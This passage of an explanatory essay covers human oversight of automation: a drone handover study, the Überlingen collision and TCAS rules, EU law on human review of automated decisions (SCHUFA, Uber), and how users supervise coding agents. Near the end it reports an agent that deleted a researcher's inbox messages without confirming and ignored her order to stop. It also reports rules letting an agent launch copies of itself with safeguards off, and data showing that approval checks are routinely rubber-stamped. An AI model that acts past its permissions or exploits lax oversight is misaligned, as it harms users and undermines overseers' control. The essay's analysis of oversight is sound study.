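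Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a set height. They penalised distance from the target, control effort and switching between human and machine. Over 1,000 simulated flights, their policy had an average total penalty of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the "human" always had control and 45.6 when the machine did, reductions of 6 and 11 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which is inconsistent with its own results. A simpler policy that switched to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had a penalty of 55.3, worse than never switching.

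The "human" was another control program, which reacted faster but carried a higher penalty, and the policy was given the probability of an override at every step in advance. Each flight lasted only three seconds, and control changed hands nearly twice in that time on average, whereas drivers in the takeover experiments needed almost three seconds to take over once.

The model has two larger limits. First, control can pass from the person to the machine only if both agree, so an F-16 governed by these rules would leave an unconscious pilot in control until it hit the ground. Second, the model gives the person and the machine the same value of D. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots and the software had opposite values because the faulty sensor sent the software readings that indicated an impending stall, and nothing in the cockpit established which value was right.

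## The Überlingen collision: conflicting orders from a controller and a machine

Late on 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller ordered the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, and within seconds their own collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The crew descended, but a cargo aircraft crossing their path was also descending, as its system had instructed. The two collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

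On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor had given the software wrong readings. Over Überlingen, both collision-avoidance systems worked as designed, and the controller's order would also have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on him. The controller and the systems both had the authority to instruct the crews, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

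### How two aircraft avoid each other

The system is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which international rules call ACAS. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude, and calculates how soon each will come closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), describes two stages of alert at cruising height. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, the pilots get a traffic advisory, a prompt to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

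The pilots should then start the manoeuvre within five seconds and aim to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves an aircraft about 750 feet in half a minute. In that time, two aircraft that start at the same height end up about 1,500 feet apart vertically if both crews obey, about 750 feet apart if one stays level, and still at the same height if one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate.

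A crew that ignores an advisory also weakens the other aircraft's protection. Training guidance from 1997, reprinted in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), explains that this leaves the other aircraft's system less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS at all, because coordination has restricted its choices. (ICAO is the UN agency that sets international aviation standards.)

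### One controller and two workstations

Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. Two were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest about twenty minutes earlier, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies.

Technicians' work on the control system that night had disabled the visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup telephone system was faulty.

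A delayed Airbus was approaching the small airport at Friedrichshafen, and the Zurich controller lost time trying to telephone the tower there. An alert had sounded at the control centre in Karlsruhe, where controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. To keep the two aircraft that collided the required distance apart, the Zurich controller needed to order one of them to descend at least a minute earlier than he did. A technical expert and a system manager were on hand, but he didn't know they were there to support him.

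### The last minute

The airliner was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The cargo aircraft was a Boeing 757 with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The times below come from BFU's reconstruction.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 62 | The Boeing's co-pilot handed over to the captain and went to the lavatory |
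| 50 | Both crews received a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller began ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | He finished speaking and the Tupolev started down; TCAS told its crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and started down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS called for a faster descent |
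| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilot in command, an instructor, told the pilot flying to descend before the controller had finished speaking. When TCAS then issued a "climb" advisory, a co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed this out. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The co-pilot mentioned the climb advisory again eight seconds before the collision.

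The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. His order began only seven seconds before the advisory, but the instructor had time to commit to it. The instructor knew that his own aircraft had received both instructions, but he apparently did not realise that TCAS had almost certainly told the other crew to descend.

The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisory. No automatic link sent the advisories to Zurich, so he depended on a report from one of the crews. The Boeing's captain was flying alone at first, and the controller and the Tupolev were using the radio frequency, so the report came 23 seconds after the advisory. By then, the controller had seen the Tupolev start down, decided that the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus. He missed the Boeing's report, which coincided with a call from the Airbus on the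 other frequency. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

### What the manuals and rules said

A pilot who looked for a rule about conflicting instructions could have found support for either answer.

| Document | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| ICAO's rules of the air | They remained responsible for avoiding a collision, including by manoeuvres based on TCAS |
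| ICAO's technical standards | They must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| ICAO's flight procedures | TCAS assisted them, and they kept "full authority" to choose |
| ICAO's 1997 training guidance | They should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS was a "backup" to air traffic control, but they must follow it except in an emergency |
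| Tupolev flight manual | Keeping a lookout and obeying controllers came first, but manoeuvring against TCAS was prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | They should follow TCAS immediately and never manoeuvre the opposite way |

The Tupolev crew's manual contained two rules that they could not both follow once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS a climb. The word "backup" could also mean either a system for use when no controller is available or one that takes precedence when the controller's measures have failed. The BFU says the designers intended the second meaning.

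The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and neither the pilot flying nor the instructor had received a real resolution advisory before.

The BFU names the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and control room staffing as systemic ones. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The contradictory rules seem a more important cause of the crew's choice than the staffing. Better staffing would probably have prevented this conflict, but controllers will sometimes make mistakes, and TCAS exists for those occasions.

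### The earlier warning over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in the same way. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), an ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, a controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS commanded it to climb and a DC-10 to descend. Both aircraft descended. After last-second manoeuvres by both crews, the 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. The sudden movements injured 100 people on the 747.

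The 747's pilot could see the other aircraft and judged that descending would avoid a collision. The investigators found that pilots can rarely judge another aircraft's motion correctly at such speeds and heights until it is very close. If he had climbed as TCAS instructed, his aircraft would have been at 37,800 feet when the two came closest, well above the descending DC-10.

In an interim report in June 2001, Japanese investigators blamed a near collision involving Japan Airlines on communication errors and manoeuvres that went against the collision warning system, TCAS (*JAL near collision report released*, The Japan Times, 2001). They asked their government to study how pilots react to such warnings. Their final report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Fullbrook (2002) reports that they wanted international rules to give TCAS priority over the controller.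 They had identified the danger a year before Überlingen, but no clear international rule had followed.

### Why both crews need the same rule

Each crew over Überlingen could follow either TCAS or the controller. The controller had given the Boeing no new order, so following him meant staying level. The table shows the rough vertical distance between the aircraft in each case, assuming that any aircraft that climbed or descended moved 750 feet.

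| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | 1,500 feet | 750 feet |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | 0 feet | 750 feet |

Either rule would have worked if both crews had followed it. EUROCONTROL's simulations confirmed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

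The combination at the top right avoids a collision only because the controller gave the Boeing no instruction. If he had told it to climb, both aircraft would have climbed and could have collided.

Suppose each crew follows TCAS with probability q and otherwise follows the controller, without knowing what the other will do. The chance of the fatal combination is then q(1 − q). It is 9 per cent if q is 0.1, 25 per cent if q is 0.5, 9 per cent again if q is 0.9, and 1 per cent if q is 0.99. In this kind of encounter, persuading half of all pilots to follow TCAS is more dangerous than persuading hardly any. (When the controller has noticed nothing and gives no order, each additional crew that follows TCAS helps.)

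A crew may be right that the controller's plan is better, but following it helps only if the other crew follows it too. The 747 might have descended safely if the DC-10 had stayed level, but the DC-10's crew was correctly following TCAS. A consistent rule that both crews know is therefore safer than a better decision made by only one of them.

There are good reasons for all crews to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. It instructs both crews almost simultaneously, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time and may not have noticed the danger. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

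The rule still needs exceptions. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and warnings about the ground take priority over TCAS instructions. A crew may also be unable to climb as fast as TCAS requires. Under the same safety advice, pilots near their maximum altitude should climb at least a little and not descend, so that they don't work against the other crew.

### Clearer rules and later systems

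On 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to ensure pilots follow TCAS even when a controller's instructions conflict with it. It then amended its flight procedures and required airlines' manuals to cover TCAS from November 2003, as ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains. The current British rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

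The amended text of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority", in keeping with the view that pilots should have the final say. This clause makes sense when a climb ordered by TCAS would stall the aircraft, but it would be dangerous if pilots took it as permission to choose between TCAS and the controller.

Engineers have also made TCAS better at coping with a crew that disobeys. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost level with each other. In a EUROCONTROL simulation, a modification developed before the accident reversed the advice in time for the Boeing to avoid the Tupolev, provided the Boeing's crew followed it. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe,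 allows reversals in similar cases, though *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, notes that some airspace still permits older versions.

A newer system, ACAS X, chooses its advisories by solving a Markov decision process, the planning method that Friday used for meetings. Better advisories still can't prevent a collision if a crew acts against them too late for the other aircraft to respond.

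BFU also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. Some control centres now display them, but another ACAS II Bulletin warns pilots that a controller may not know about an advisory until they report it. At Überlingen, an immediate display would have given the controller about seven seconds before he repeated his order. He could have stayed silent, as the rules already required after a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but he would have had little time to do more. On a screen that refreshed every 12 seconds, the advisory might not have appeared in time.

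The most direct remedy is for the autopilot to fly the manoeuvre. Airbus introduced this on the A380 in 2009. On aircraft without such a mode, pilots fly it by hand, and IATA, the airlines' association, advises them to disconnect the autopilot first. Automatic flying removes delay and argument only in the cockpit of the aircraft that has it. It would have changed little on the Boeing, whose captain obeyed within two seconds. On the Tupolev it could have prevented the collision, provided the instructor left it on.

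Until every aircraft has such a mode, safety depends on how often pilots comply with advisories. IATA advises airlines to check this in recorded flight data, which are more reliable than a crew's memory of a frightening event. Airlines should separately count advisories that conflict with a controller's order, because an overall compliance rate could hide crews' failure to follow them. If 20 of every 1,000 advisories conflicted with an order and crews disobeyed all 20, an airline could still report 98 per cent compliance.

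## European law on the person who can overrule an automated decision

European law requires that a person be able to overrule automated decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a driver. Aviation rules take the opposite approach, and now tell pilots to obey a collision-avoidance system when it disagrees with a controller. European law also describes what the person reviewing a decision needs. It is fairly clear about their right to change the decision, but covers the time they need to consider it in much less detail.

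### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

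Where an exception applies, the affected person can still contest the decision, put their own case and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 grants these rights under the exceptions for contracts and consent, and the court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

A human can enter the process before the decision or after it. If an employee takes a real part beforehand, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the machine decides alone under an exception, an employee has to review the case when the affected person asks. This gives companies a reason to assign an employee a token role before the decision, because doing so might exempt them from the whole article.

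When a person reviews an automated decision afterwards, the decision normally stands until the review is finished. The GDPR gives a company a month to respond to a request, and up to two more months if the case is complicated. The delay harms the driver who has no income or the applicant who has no loan, but has almost no effect on the company, which has to supply the reviewer.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

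The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, dismissing workers or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. *Article 14* sets out what the system's supplier must enable overseers to do, and *Article 26* specifies whom the organisation using the system must put in charge of oversight. The table compares their wording with the quantities used for the earlier cases.

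| Quantity | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Competence and training; the means to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of over-reliance on it | How many wrong decisions an overseer should be able to catch |
| Availability | "Necessary support"; a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use | Cases per overseer, time per case, how soon someone must respond |
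| Authorisation | Authority; the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Whether an overseer who often does so will suffer for it |

The AI Act is least specific about the overseer's availability. An employer could give one trained and authorised person 400 decisions to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A court might well find that this isn't effective oversight, but the Act sets no numerical limit on workload, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

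The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not specify how much time they get. It does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under the law.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Systems meant for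 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments did not change the wording of the Article 26 duty. They did change a related duty, so that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with, rather than ensure that this understanding is sufficient. Until December 2027, people who want to challenge an automated decision will mostly depend on the GDPR, which European courts have interpreted in two important cases.

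### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan from the records of others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

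Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. This was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The CJEU applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The agency therefore makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender then "draws strongly" on it.

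Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to applicants because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the test, control lies where the outcome is settled, regardless of whose name is on the refusal letter. A loan officer who could in theory lend to applicants with low credit scores, but almost never does, has little more control than a user whose assistant acts unless she objects. But the court gave no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a bank that refuses, say, 60 per cent of these applicants.

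The ruling also makes it harder to choose a reviewer. An employee at SCHUFA can correct a score but can't grant a loan, and the loan officer who can grant it may not know whether the score is right. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility for a system should match their ability and authority to control it, but here that control is split between two companies, and an applicant may have to persuade both.

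According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced.

### Uber: when a review is only symbolic

SCHUFA had no human in its part of the process. Uber, by contrast, said that its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team in Kraków then decided whether to close a driver's account. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that the decisions were really automated.

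The four drivers lost at first. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the lower court counted a unanimous final decision by two employees as human intervention. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that its team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

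European data protection authorities set the test for human involvement in their guidelines. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the involvement must be more than a gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a job title or a second signature is not enough.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing their account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is only indirect evidence of this, since an employee can hold one without listening. But it does give the reviewer facts the software lacked, such as a closed road that explains a suspicious detour.

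Uber bore the burden of showing what its reviewers did, and it failed to. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the Kraków team approved every case without scrutiny. Placing the burden on Uber seems right, because a dismissed driver cannot find out how long anyone spent on the file.

The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted and roughly how much. It accepted that Uber had trade secrets but not that they justified withholding everything. Six months later, a district court found Uber still hadn't complied for two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union, says Uber had supplied only more information about the human review.

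The driver who got an interview also requested an explanation, but without success. The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. As a result, someone whose case gets a genuine human review can learn less about the software than someone whose review is a sham. Metikoš objects that an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers a broader Austrian interpretation from 2020. The final AI Act partly closes the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk systems.

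In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations in which it found no human involvement. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) says the deactivations included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

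A new collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also breach Article 22. Human review before each decision would be much harder here, because passengers won't wait for someone in Kraków to approve the choice of driver. Any human check would have to come afterwards or cover the allocation rules as a whole.

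EU law has since become more specific about dismissals. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. It also addresses the gaps in the table above by requiring platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight, protect overseers from punishment for overruling the system, and answer a worker's request for review within two weeks.

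### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even a real review can make decisions worse. Suppose software closes 1,000 drivers' accounts and 20 of the closures are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors corrects 12, but if they also wrongly reverse 2 per cent of the 980 correct closures, they add almost 20 new errors. The review is worthwhile only if dismissing an honest driver is at least 1.6 times as bad as keeping a dishonest one. That may well be true, but a company should have to work out whether it is.

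In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and shifting blame onto the front-line staff who operate them. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the planned oversight works.

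An experiment for the European Commission supports his first point. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system. They had relevant experience and full authority to disagree, like the people Article 26 describes.

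In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice helped overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

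American judges may overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial, and they often do so wrongly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. All of these judges had the same authority to overrule, so having that authority evidently does little to show who should use it.

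Some reviewers do catch errors. In a Pennsylvania county, a fault made software display wrong risk scores to staff who screen reports of child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They also had the caller's account and other records. A reviewer who has only the same information as the software, like the radiologists who looked at the same image as their AI, is less likely to notice a mistake.

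### What the right is for

How rarely reviewers disagree with automated decisions isn't enough to show whether mandatory review is worthwhile, though its critics often cite this. If a bank's staff uphold 98 per cent of automated refusals, review can look like an expensive formality. But in the example of 1,000 closures with 20 errors, reviewers who corrected every error would also uphold 98 per cent of the decisions.

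| Reviewer | Decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reverses 20 at random | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Finds most of the errors | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |

The last two reviewers disagree with the software equally often, but one leaves nearly ten times as many errors uncorrected as the other. Even a reviewer who never disagrees might be right, if the software made no mistakes that month. An organisation can test a reviewer by including some decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. The critics have a strong case when a reviewer fails that test or the organisation has never run it.

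Defenders of the right have another answer, which doesn't depend on accuracy. Article 22 lets people put their case and contest the result, which they can't do without reasons and someone with the power to respond. A driver who learns why Uber closed the account can correct a false record or go to court, however accurate the software is on average. This argument strongly supports review on request. It gives much weaker support to having an employee approve every decision in advance, because the affected person takes no part in that.

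The right also helps only those who use it, and people who have just lost their income may not know it exists. Regulators should therefore look at contested cases separately from routine ones. They should ask how long each reviewer had, what the affected person could add, and how often that changed the result.

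## Software agents that ask a person before acting

Uber's risk team decided each driver's case separately, but a programmer supervising a coding agent may have to approve dozens or even hundreds of actions in a day. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on a computer. It can work for an hour or more on one instruction, and at almost every step it could go ahead, ask its user a question, wait or stop. Similar agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing, which developers call computer use.

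An agent makes an approval request when it pauses to ask the user to allow or refuse a specific action, such as running a command that deletes a folder. It asks a clarifying question when it needs information, such as which of two folders the user meant. The user can also interrupt the agent while it works, or take over and do the next step herself.

A user can reduce the number of approval requests by writing permission rules beforehand. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. OpenAI's agent, Codex, combines rules with a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer that the agent can't leave without permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox normally covers the folder the user is working in and has no network access. A company can also set rules for all its staff. OpenAI's *Running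 Codex safely* explains that the company lets its own agents reach expected network destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

In 2026, developers moved many approvals from the user to software. Since August, Claude Code has by default used a second model to check risky actions on its individual and team plans. Codex offers a similar mode, and the coding tool Cursor has made its version the default for new users. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex operates other applications, requests to use them still go directly to the user.

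### Taking over work in progress

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption from takeover. An interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user also gets direct control of the browser, the desktop or a step in the agent's plan. Some agents also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent uses a sensitive site such as a bank's. Watch mode has the same weakness as Level 2 driving automation, because the user may be present without paying attention.

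Feng and colleagues do not specify what should happen to an action already under way. The agent could abandon it at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done, and the best choice depends on the action. An agent halfway through editing a file can usually stop and restore the old version. If it is moving records between databases, stopping at once could leave some records in both and others in neither, so it should finish the step or reverse all of it. It can't take back an email it has sent, and a job it has started on another computer may keep running after the agent stops.

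A stop button also has to work even when the model ignores instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction in the conversation works only if the model follows it, whereas software outside the model can cut off its access to the inbox. The user still needs time to react, and if that takes eight seconds, an agent that deletes ten messages a second will have deleted 80.

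A user who takes over from an agent has to know what she has taken over, which is also difficult for drivers and pilots. The agent should give her a list of the actions it has finished, those still running and those she can reverse. Few users keep such a record themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, only 20 per cent said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

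### What usage logs show

The largest field study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

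Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The numbers fit either description. Experienced users interrupt four more times per hundred turns, which may or may not make up for the approvals they have given up.

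Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study lists the most common reasons for Claude Code's questions and for people's interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
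| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical context | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

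Most of these interruptions were to steer the work. Wu and colleagues found the same in their survey, where 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The logs can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, or whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching the screen. If nobody noticed a harmful action, nobody interrupted it, so it is missing from the count of interruptions. Claude classified the reasons for each stop, and the data cover only one company's products.

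Another problem with comparing new and experienced users is that the experienced ones may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The figures for automatic approval include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. The increase therefore doesn't show how far an ordinary user's habits change with practice.

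Later figures show users giving up more control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, which can do almost anything the user can. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

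### Why more requests can mean less oversight

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Finding out whether they are careless requires including some requests they should reject, as it does with reviewers of automated dismissals.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each tester's coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users, whose refusal rate may be higher.

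The table applies the 13.6 per cent rate to an invented case in which an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. It assumes that a hurried user spends ten seconds on each request, and that a careful user spends a minute and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. In the last two rows, software picks out 20 requests for the user to review, including four of the five harmful ones.

| What the user reviews | Time spent | Harmful actions caught |
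|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, in a hurry | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.7 of 5 |
| All 1,000, carefully | 16 hours 40 minutes | 4 of 5 |
| The selected 20, carefully | 20 minutes | 3.2 of 5 |
| The selected 20, like a tester early in a session | 3 minutes | 0.7 of 5 |

A hurried user spends about four hours for every harmful action caught. Reading all 1,000 requests carefully would take two working days, so nobody will do it. Carefully reading a selection of 20 would take far less time, and would be a better use of time than hurrying through all 1,000 even if the selection included only one of the five harmful requests.

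*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how fatigue affects a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the software sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones did. When it sent fewer, it let through too many dangerous actions without review. The simulation shows that more requests can make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but the rate at which they tire is an assumption.

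Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because the testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many requests. As the last row of the table shows, fewer requests save the user time, but if she still reads them no better than those testers did, she catches no more dangerous commands than before.

Part of the trouble is what the requests contain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically,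 and in 31, the request hadn't told them enough to judge it. (A few reports involved both.)

People push back when they can evaluate what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that users read the plans.

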